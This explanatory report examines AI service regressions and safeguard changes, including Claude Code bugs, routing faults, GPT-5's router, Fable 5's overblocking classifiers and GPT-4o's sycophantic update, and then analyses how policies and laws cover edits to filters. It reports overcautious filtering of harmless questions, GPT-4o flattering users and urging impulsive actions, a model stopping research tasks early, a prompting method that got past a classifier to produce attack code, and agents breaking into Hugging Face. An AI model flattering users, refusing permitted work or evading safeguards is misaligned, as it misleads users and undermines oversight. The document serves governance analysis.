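The second change was to the program's code. A model's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so it has a record of why it made each edit. Reloading a long conversation after a break takes a lot of computation, and on 26 March Anthropic released code that made Claude Code drop the old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept dropping the reasoning at every later turn, so the model could see its edits but only the latest piece of the reasoning behind them. Users saw repetition and odd choices of tools, and some used up their allowance faster than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

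The faulty code had been through the normal code controls, including human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. These checks missed the bug because it appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, just as CrowdStrike's 12 test cases missed a fault that appeared only with a specific pattern in field 21. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. The reviewer found the bug with the newer Opus 4.7 model and all the related code to read, but not with Opus 4.6.

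The remaining change was one line in the system prompt. On 16 April, the day it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which costs more but helps on hard problems. Staff had tested the line for several weeks and found no loss in the tests they chose. During the investigation, they ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. It did not say what that test measured or whether 3% meant three percentage points.

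Anthropic wrote the limit with Opus 4.7 in mind, but it also applied to two older models. The company attributed the worse answers to the limit in combination with other prompt edits, so testing the limit alone might not have revealed the problem. Because Anthropic introduced the limit on the same day as a new model, users who noticed worse answers could easily have blamed the model.

Version 2.1.116 of Claude Code removed the line, so at least in this case a prompt edit shipped with the code instead of by a separate fast route like CrowdStrike's. The line had weeks of testing but still made the product worse, because the tests didn't cover what it damaged.

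Anthropic did not say how many users any of the three changes affected. The lower default probably affected most people using the two models, since most kept it. The loss of reasoning affected only sessions with a long break, but such breaks are common in a working day.

The timing of the changes helps explain the confusion. From 26 March to 7 April, two of them were making answers worse. Between 10 and 16 April none was, and then Anthropic added the length limit. Anthropic wrote that the combination "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation", and that at first neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. Many staff had been using a build for testing new features, not the one customers had.

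Anthropic promised that more staff would use the public version of Claude Code and that it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the product's system prompt. It also built tools that make prompt edits easier to review, and told its engineers to apply an instruction meant for one model only to that model. It promised waiting periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce quality, but these depend on someone recognising the risk, and in April the staff who tested the length limit were confident that it was harmless. The broad tests are the stronger safeguard because they apply to every prompt edit, whatever its author expects. Anthropic promised them only for Claude Code and did not say how it handles the prompts of its other products.

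### Requests sent to the wrong servers

Anthropic had a longer fault in 2025 and described it in more detail. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults that made Claude's answers worse between August and early September. Anthropic runs its models on several groups of servers, and routing rules pick one for each request. That August, some servers were set up for an unreleased feature, a context window of one million tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, and the context window is how much text a model can take in at once.) On 5 August the routing system started sending some ordinary short requests to those servers, and users got worse answers from them. Anthropic did not explain why the answers were worse.

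For more than three weeks the fault affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Then, on 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests so that no server has too many. The change inadvertently sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, 20 times the original share. The change would presumably have done no harm without the older fault. Similarly, CrowdStrike's rule of 19 July 2024 triggered a mismatch that had been in the sensor since February.

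About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. That is far more than 0.8% because a programmer sends many messages. If each of 50 messages had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, the chance of at least one going to the wrong server would be 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%. The chances were not independent, though, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Stickiness reduces the number of people affected but gives each of them a long run of bad answers.

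Misrouting was much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

Anthropic released a corrected routing rule on 4 September, and it reached all of the company's own platform by 16 September, six weeks after the fault began. Before the rollout was complete, *Model output quality* (2025), on Anthropic's status page, reported in an entry of 12 September that the company had deployed a mitigation for each problem and saw none continuing.

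Two other faults overlapped with this one. On 25 August Anthropic put a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips, and the models there occasionally produced out-of-place characters, such as Thai words in an English answer. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to the release process. The other fault came from a code change. Engineers rewrote the part of the program that picks the next token, which exposed a bug in the compiler (the software that translates code for the chip) that sometimes made the program pick completely wrong tokens. The postmortem dates this release to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, and the engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

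Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and releases changes to a small canary group first. It did not say which of these the load-balancing change went through. The tests it did run missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may record a success. Users had complained since early August, but at first this looked like the usual variation in feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Privacy rules that protected users also limited which conversations engineers could read for evidence.

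The company responded by writing tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and by promising to run quality tests continuously on the servers customers use. The second measure best suits the routing fault, because the fault was in how requests were matched to servers, which happens only in the live system. The weights and most servers were fine, so a test on a correctly configured server would have found nothing wrong.

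### The switcher at the GPT-5 launch

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it was a group of models, though many users took it for a single one. Some of the models were fast and cheap, and others were slower because they reasoned at length before answering. A router chose between them for each message. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the autoswitcher and told reporters that it would replace a confusing menu of models. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) lists the variants, which OpenAI had described in the safety report it published with the model.

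GPT-5's router failed on the model's first day. Altman wrote on 8 August that, the previous day, the router had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (reproduced in Willison, 2025). According to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), some queries that should have gone to the reasoning model did not. Meanwhile, users were posting examples of simple mistakes in maths and geography.

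OpenAI has said much less about this failure than Anthropic did about its own. Altman did not explain what broke, how many people it affected, how the company noticed, or how the router had been reviewed and tested. He said the rollout was slower than planned, so only some ChatGPT users can have had GPT-5 that day. The failure was also partly a model-release failure, since the router launched with the new models. But OpenAI fixed it without retraining anything, and Altman could promise that GPT-5 would seem smarter "starting today".

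It's hard to say how much of the disappointment the router caused. Axios judged that the fast model was not nearly as large an advance as the reasoning one, and many people were upset at losing the older GPT-4o. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routing, told Goldman that getting a router to work well is "very nontrivial" and can be as hard as building a large online shop's recommendation system. He also suspected, but couldn't confirm, that OpenAI's router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, whose answers then disagreed slightly.

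Altman promised to adjust when the router switches to the reasoning model, to show which model was answering, and to make it easier to ask for the reasoning model directly. He also let paying customers go back to GPT-4o. Showing the model's name lets users recognise a routing fault, though it doesn't prevent one.

### Filters that blocked too much

Routing rules can also work with safety classifiers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that watch for dangerous requests on subjects such as hacking and biology. When a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model, at that time Claude Opus 4.8. The company calls this a fallback. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that the company had tuned the safeguards conservatively, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5%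 of sessions.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the harmless question "What is protein?" caused a downgrade the day after the launch but soon got a normal answer. Anthropic presumably changed something in between, but the public record doesn't show what it changed or what checks the change passed. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

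The blogger thezvi defended the broad filters in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that Anthropic would not have released the model to the public without them, so the realistic alternative to using Opus for 5% of requests was using it for all of them. The same reasoning applies to any cautious release. Cloudflare releases new software versions to a few customers and then adds more, whereas Anthropic started Fable 5 with a limited range of subjects and planned to add more. But Anthropic's approach affects everyone who asks about a blocked subject at once, and a nurse with a question about a lab result got the weaker model for weeks.

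Under one of the launch safeguards, Anthropic planned to lower the quality of an answer without telling the user if the request appeared to involve building advanced language models. The possible methods included altering the prompt, adjusting the model's settings, and adding steering vectors, which are numbers that shift a model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. The company had disclosed this on page 13 of a long safety report. Researchers objected that they could no longer tell a weak answer from a sabotaged one, and on 10 June Anthropic changed the policy. WinBuzzer (2026) quotes its apology for making "the wrong trade-off" and its announcement that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead. The article calls the safeguard a measure against distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers), but the announcement it quotes refers to the development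 of frontier models.

Anthropic put the share of traffic affected at about 0.03%. The Russian news report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) adds that this traffic came from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and that an Anthropic spokesman, Edwin Arbus, again called the hidden measures a mistake in November. Seven weeks before the launch, in its account of the Claude Code problems, the company had written that it never intentionally degrades its models. Anthropic distinguishes between restricting particular abilities and deliberately doing a user's task badly. That distinction is fair for a visible refusal, but much harder to maintain when the restriction is a worse answer presented as a normal one.

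A classifier can also miss what it should catch. Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The US government learned of this and applied export controls to the model on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone for 19 days, until 1 July. Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the gap in the classifier was minor, since several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

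To close it, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It warned that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding, but didn't say how much more often. Of the changes described so far, this is the only one that an outside body checked. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extremely strong.

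*The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a software developer's blog post (paddo, 2026), reports that many users insisted in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. An outside testing company took about a day to establish that the weights had not changed and that a new classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had said it would notify users whenever this happened, but many apparently did not connect the notices with the quality of the work.

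Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August. At launch it had blocked almost every biology question. Over several weeks staff rewrote the rules defining what it should catch, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, retrained it and checked that it still generally reacted to dangerous material. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The original classifier had been in place for 59 days, though nobody could use the model for 19 of them. Anthropic did not say whether it released the new version in stages.

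### One model sold as two products

Anthropic went further in its next release and used the settings to divide one model into two products. On 1 September 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as "two configurations" of one model "sharing identical model weights". Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can directly use Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in areas such as biology. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also shared one underlying model.

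The safeguards between the two products therefore restrict access in the way a release decision normally would. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Classifiers and routing rules keep that help from the general public, and the company can change them in an afternoon without touching the weights. If an engineer updating a list of customer accounts applied the Mythos settings to everybody by mistake, the public would have access to a product that Anthropic had decided to restrict, even though no model had changed. There is no sign that this has happened, and Anthropic may well have controls that would prevent it, but the opening sections of the system card don't describe them.

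Anthropic's review before launch covered the settings as well as the model, just as Microsoft's certification of CrowdStrike's sensor covered the content files that existed at the time. The safety report gives the configuration used for each evaluation. Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to test the model's underlying abilities and Fable 5.1 to test what the public gets. For biology, the company kept the safeguards it had used with Fable 5.

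The settings also affect ordinary work. According to paddo's blog post, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, and Anthropic attributed the gap in a footnote to cybersecurity filters interrupting tasks unrelated to security. The post also reports that in Anthropic's tests of attacks on the model, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. If so, a rule meant to make the product safer sometimes moves users to a model that is easier to attack.

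When Anthropic tested the model in its own chat product, safety instructions in the system prompt improved how it handled harmful requests. A clumsy edit to the prompt could remove some of that protection, just as the length limit made Claude Code less capable.

### A retrained model that passed review

Even a full review of a new model can miss problems. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The update changed the model's weights. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, to the point of validating their doubts, encouraging their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had combined several changes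 to training that each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

OpenAI tested the model on mathematics, coding and conversation, ran safety checks, had experienced staff try it, and compared it with the old version in a trial with a small number of users. The scores were good and the users liked it, so the company went ahead even though some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests measured flattery. The user trial, in effect a canary, measured approval, which flattery increases.

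By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had seen enough complaints to act, and late that night staff edited the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. Like Cloudflare's global off switch in 2019, the prompt edit was the fastest way to limit the damage, here from a model that had passed every stage of review.

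In late 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on open research problems and found that the model stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions. Later tests showed that changing the model's instructions and the software around it could reduce these early stops.

OpenAI said it would start treating problems such as flattery as reasons to block a launch, add tests for flattery, and consider a trial phase for volunteers. It also promised to announce even small updates. It had said little about this one because it expected the effect to be subtle.

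### Who noticed, and what checks came first

The companies' accounts differ in how much they reveal about the checks before each release.

| Change | How long it lasted | Who was affected | Checks the company described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained GPT-4o, 2025 | About 4 days | GPT-4o users in ChatGPT | Tests, expert trials, safety checks, a trial with users |
| GPT-5 switcher, 2025 | Part of a day | Not stated | None |
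| Load-balancing change, 2025 | 6 days until a fix, 18 until it reached the whole platform | 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour | None for this change |
| Claude Code's default effort, 2026 | 34 days | Not stated | Tests of quality and speed |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning, 2026 | 15 days | Sessions idle for over an hour | Reviews, several kinds of test, staff use |
| Claude Code's length limit, 2026 | 4 days | Not stated | Several weeks of testing |

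The two changes on this list that were reviewed most fully, a retrained model and a piece of code, still went wrong. That weakens the idea that AI companies could avoid these failures just by putting prompts and settings through the checks they use for everything else. But this list, like the one of famous outages, leaves out the bad changes that reviews stopped.

The public record does not show what review the load-balancing change and the switcher received. This is only weak evidence that they had none, since companies don't have to list their checks and OpenAI published no postmortem of the switcher. Every account here comes from the company that made the mistake. No outsider has confirmed how many weeks Anthropic spent testing its length limit, or that it released the load-balancing change in good faith.

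User complaints started or drove the investigation in nearly all of these cases, and neither company credited an automatic alarm with finding the fault. At Cloudflare, by contrast, an alarm went off three minutes after the company deployed the bad firewall rule. Complaints work reasonably well for finding faults when a product gets worse at a task people care about, such as writing code, or refuses to explain what protein is, but they work badly when people like the fault, as many at first liked GPT-4o's flattery.

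User reports hardly work at all for a filter that lets too much through, because someone who gets a forbidden answer has no reason to report it. Anthropic's figure of an 85% cut for its biology filter counts only what the filter stops. Suppose that Fable 5 received a million biology questions in a day, that 20 came from people trying to make a weapon, and that the old filter stopped 900,000, including those 20. An 85% cut would leave 135,000 stopped, and that total would be almost the same whether the new filter caught all 20 dangerous requests or none of them. Anthropic gave no figure for how many harmful requests the new filter misses.

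## Which changes to an AI system must be reviewed under company policies and laws

In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter, which changed what the public could get from the model without changing the model itself. AI companies' safety policies and a few laws determine whether anyone has to review such an edit before it takes effect, but the people who wrote them mostly had new models in mind.

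In a hypothetical example, a company offers a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a classifier blocks requests for such help. In tests before the launch, the classifier stopped 990 of 1,000 attacks. It also blocks many harmless questions, so an engineer raises the cut-off for blocking without changing any weights. The classifier now stops 960 of the same attacks. The company could truthfully describe this as a fall from 99% to 96%, but 40 attacks now get through instead of 10.

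### Rules about capability

The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all contain rules about a model's capability, meaning what it could do for someone who got past its safeguards, and about the safeguards themselves.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets capability thresholds, such as "High" in biology, which a model reaches if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Before OpenAI releases a model that might reach a threshold, staff test it and report to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, which recommends what to do.

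OpenAI runs these tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the most capable settings, to find out what a determined attacker could extract. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but the classifier doesn't affect the result, so the model would get the same score before and after the engineer's edit.

The 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires a new risk analysis when the company releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any it has already analysed. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The framework's previous version called for a new assessment of an updated model if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. A model with a looser filter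 meets none of these conditions.

The capability rules would not have covered the faults in Claude Code either. That seems reasonable, since a programming assistant that answers too briefly does not endanger thousands of people.

### Rules about safeguards

OpenAI's framework also applies to "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes the company's earlier reports on the model "no longer reasonably applicable". Its examples are letting customers retrain the model, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. Changing a classifier's cut-off is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive.

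The Safeguards Report would determine whether the engineer's edit counts. In it, OpenAI sets out how a model could lead to severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. Staff choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what threshold it must meet. If the threshold for the invented classifier was 980 attacks out of 1,000, the new version fails and the old report no longer describes the product. If it was 950, the engineer could fairly conclude that the report still holds. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish these thresholds. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance.

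The Safety Advisory Group has the final say on unclear cases, but someone has to refer them, and here that would probably be the engineer who wants fewer complaints from nurses. OpenAI also commits to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they "are not working as expected", but the loosened classifier is working as the engineer expected.

The framework does let OpenAI deliberately lower its own required level of safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. It would therefore have to announce a lower standard for its biology safeguards, but not a filter that had become weaker while still meeting the old standard.

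Anthropic sets a minimum for its filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons. It promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which it introduced in 2025. A minimum is easier to check than a word like "significant", but it permits any weakening that doesn't go below it. If the 2025 filters would have stopped 950 of the 1,000 attacks, the engineer can reduce the number stopped from 990 to 960 without breaking the promise.

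Above the minimum, Anthropic relies mainly on disclosure. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models and safeguards. Afterwards it must keep to what the report describes or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report. It should also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. If the engineer loosened the classifier a week after a report, the public might not learn of it for nearly six months. Anthropic did better in August, when it published a separate account of its new biology filter.

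Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, approves "relevant" deployment decisions and may well review such changes in private, but the policy does not define which decisions are relevant. The policy also describes a stricter standard, a strong argument that misuse will not become significantly more likely, but only recommends it to the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic does not commit to its recommendations unilaterally.

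Google DeepMind uses a safety case, a written argument that the company has reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level. According to Google DeepMind (2025), an internal governance body must approve the safety case before general release, and staff continue to review and update it afterwards. Loosening a filter would weaken one of the claims in the safety case, so a careful team would review it again. But the company's explanation does not specify which changes require a new review, or whether staff must finish that review before the change goes live. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the governance section thin and found that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

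Weakening a fallback rule or the safety instructions in a system prompt would raise the same questions as loosening the classifier. An ordinary routing change like the one that spread Anthropic's faulty answers in 2025 would not, because it is unrelated to severe harm.

### OpenAI's planned rewrite

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and parts of it no longer meet the company's needs. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still judged the company's newest model by the existing thresholds.

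OpenAI described its new practice in November. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff and then to outside customers, and needs a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at every stage, and has started to use safety cases.

This improves on a test of capability alone, since a model with a weak filter should now fail the review before release. But a review done when a model moves to a new stage cannot catch an edit made months later, when customers are already using the model. The new framework would need a separate rule for changes made during the last stage.

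OpenAI also reported that monitoring its models during research uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Filters for customers may use less, but saving money and reducing user complaints both give every company a reason to lighten its safeguards after launch.

### "Substantially modified" models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The law does not require the state to approve the release.

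The law does not define "substantially modified". One could argue that the term covers the engineer's edit because the law defines an AI model broadly, as a machine-based system that turns inputs into outputs, and the classifier is part of the system the public uses. The company could respond that the only modifications the law describes are fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", in a passage about counting the computing power used in training, and that changing a cut-off uses none. The company's reading seems stronger for a change in the cut-off from 990 to 960, but would be harder to defend if the company had removed the classifier altogether.

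California's SB 53 largely lets companies decide which changes to an AI system must be reviewed. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". It must follow that framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

OpenAI meets this duty through its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which contains no test for substantial modification under that name. The closest provision is that the company "may from time to time" run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. The loosened classifier might fit that description, but OpenAI could not easily violate the provision because the evaluations are optional.

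The more detailed promises are in other documents. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the framework it wrote for SB 53, and OpenAI likewise treats its Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which can go beyond what the law requires. A California regulator trying to enforce Anthropic's minimum for classifiers would first have to show that the SB 53 framework includes it.

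The law's incident reports are unlikely to fill the gap. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". If the loosened classifier let a user obtain instructions for a weapon but the user never built the weapon, the company would probably not have to report it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so companies subject to it will probably face the same uncertainty. Anthropic has proposed a national law requiring companies to publish system cards (safety reports on their models) and keep them "updated if models are substantially modified". That law would create the same uncertainty unless Congress defined "substantially modified".

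### The European test

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of very large harm. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also summarizes what the company does under the code.

For models under the Act, OpenAI commits to updating its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". This wording fits the engineer's edit better than California's does. OpenAI considers how well the safeguards work when it accepts a model's remaining risk, so a weaker safeguard can undermine that judgment even if the model has not changed. Under the code, a company that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before releasing it.

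Somebody still has to decide whether four times as many successful attacks is a material difference. OpenAI could decide this beforehand, because it has also committed to documenting foreseeable conditions under which its justification might fail. One condition could be that the classifier stops fewer than 980 of the 1,000 test attacks. The engineer would then know that an edit needs a new assessment if the classifier stops only 960 afterward, without having to judge whether the difference is material.

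OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, but it will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one. That exception would cover a weaker filter on the same model, so the regular check would not catch an edit that the engineer had failed to mention.

### Change control in US government systems

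Rules for US government computers have covered settings for much longer. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53, and its section on configuration management (CM) applies to both new and existing systems. CM-4 requires an organisation to analyse how a change could affect security and privacy before making it. CM-3 requires somebody to review and approve each controlled change with that analysis in mind. CM-6 defines configuration settings as parameters that can affect the "security and privacy posture or functionality of the system", which includes a classifier's cut-off.

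CM-3 also has a gap, because each organisation decides which types of change to control. An AI company that sells a cloud service to federal agencies could leave its classifier's settings off the list, just as another company could decide that no edit to such settings is a substantial modification. But CM-3 requires a written list, so an auditor could ask why the settings were missing.

NIST also took account of the need for speed that CrowdStrike stressed. Control SI-3, on protection against malicious software, requires organisations to update that protection automatically as new releases appear, in accordance with their configuration management policy. Updates to security software are therefore subject to change control like other changes, but an organisation can write a faster procedure for them.

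Congress asked CrowdStrike about this standard after the September 2024 hearing. Andrew Garbarino, the subcommittee's chairman, asked in writing whether the company had analysed the security impact of proposed changes, "consistent with documented NIST security controls", before making them in its environments under FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. He also asked what CrowdStrike would do to protect federal systems from another such outage.

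In the hearing record of the House Committee on Homeland Security, CrowdStrike gave one answer to both questions. It said that it valued its federal customers and that its new controls served all users, including agencies in FedRAMP environments. It then listed measures it had adopted after the outage, including the staged rollout. In that answer, the company did not say whether it had analysed the impact of content updates before the outage, or whether it believed that NIST's controls applied to them.

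CrowdStrike may have done an analysis that missed the fault, or it may have left content off its list of controlled changes. It could also have argued that the controls covered its cloud service and not the sensors on customers' machines, where the crashes happened. The company cited its validator in reply to another question, but the validator checked only a file's form. CM-4 calls for an analysis of what a change might do.

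### Medical software and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar problem with medical devices that contain software. For many devices, the maker needs a new clearance for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", whatever kind of file the change is in. Suppose a program examines brain scans and alerts doctors to possible strokes. If its maker moved a cut-off so that the program found 96% of strokes instead of 99%, the maker would very probably need a new clearance, even though the program's code had not changed.

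Getting a new clearance for every change would be slow, so since December 2022 US law has let medical device makers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

An AI company could work the same way with its own safety group or an outside reviewer. The reviewer might approve in advance any new cut-off at which the classifier stops at least 980 of the 1,000 attacks, provided that staff run the test first and keep the results. The engineer could then adjust the filter several times a day within that limit. An edit that left the classifier stopping only 960 attacks would need a new review.

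The European AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. When the rules for these systems take effect, a company will need a new assessment after it substantially modifies one. Changes to a learning system will not count as substantial modifications if the company planned and documented them in the first assessment.

The medical comparison has limits. Strokes do not change to avoid detection, but attackers constantly look for new ways past a classifier, so a fixed set of 1,000 attacks becomes less informative each month. The FDA can also inspect a manufacturer and order products off the market, while the reviewer of an AI company's plan is usually a colleague of the engineer.

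| Rule | What brings a change under it | Effect on the loosened classifier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A significant change in deployment conditions that outdates an earlier report | Review first, if OpenAI considers the change significant |
| Anthropic's policy | Safeguards below a minimum, or noteworthy changes | Allowed above the minimum; disclosure generally in the next Risk Report |
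| Google DeepMind's framework | Continuing review of the safety case | Depends on internal judgment |
| California's SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" model | Probably none |
| EU code, as OpenAI applies it | The basis for accepting the risk is "materially undermined" | New assessment first, if OpenAI considers the change material |
| NIST's change control | Any change on the organisation's own list | Analysis and approval first, if the list includes it |
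| FDA rules, by analogy | A change that could significantly affect safety | New application, unless an approved plan covers it |

### The cost of reviewing every edit

Developers have a good reason not to send every edit to a committee, because some safety fixes are urgent. In non-binding plans from October 2024, which are still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described how it would respond to a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Staff would quickly retrain the classifiers, then validate and test them against the new method. If they could not fix the classifier at once, they would adjust the model's prompt to reinforce its safety rules.

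Suppose somebody posts a working jailbreak on a Friday evening and the safety group next meets on Tuesday. If the prompt edit that would block it needs the group's approval, the jailbreak keeps working until at least Tuesday. CrowdStrike made the same argument about speed for its content updates, and it is at least as strong for prompt edits, because anyone can copy a jailbreak from a website.

The argument supports fast approval for edits that strengthen a safeguard, but the engineer's edit weakens one. The classifier has blocked a nurse's harmless question for two months, and the nurse can wait another four days. Similarly, under FDA guidance, a medical device maker generally needs no new clearance for a software change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity, as long as the change affects nothing else.

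A company cannot always tell whether an edit will strengthen or weaken a safeguard. Moving a classifier's cut-off has a predictable effect, but a retrained classifier might stop a new jailbreak and miss twenty older ones that its predecessor caught. The effect of a new sentence in the system prompt is even harder to predict. The company would have to test each edit against its stored attacks and release it only if no more of them succeeded than before. A computer can run these tests in perhaps minutes or hours, and only edits that fail would need committee review. OpenAI argued in its 2025 framework that more frequent releases call for automated evaluations of this kind, though it was writing about tests of new models.

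Such a test would also leave staff less room to understate a change. GovAI reports that one justification for Anthropic's rewritten policy was that the old one discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have led to very costly safeguards or even a pause. Staff who know that a "significant" change means weeks of review have a similar reason to call their change insignificant. They would find it harder to dispute a count of successful attacks, although the company would still choose which attacks to count.

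The company also has to choose which version to compare each edit with. Suppose a rule requires review whenever an edit to a classifier lets through more than 10 additional attacks out of 1,000. An engineer makes ten edits over a year, and each lets through 5 more. None requires review, but the classifier now stops 940 attacks instead of 990, so six times as many succeed as at launch. The company would notice this only if it compared each edit with the version it reviewed before launch, not just with the previous version.

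## Whether a staged rollout would catch a bad change to an AI system

Tests against stored attacks and questions cover only what somebody thought to store, so some engineers want changes to prompts and filters to go through a staged rollout as well. Others think a staged rollout matters less for AI systems, because a company can undo a change on its own servers in minutes.

### Releasing in stages or repairing quickly

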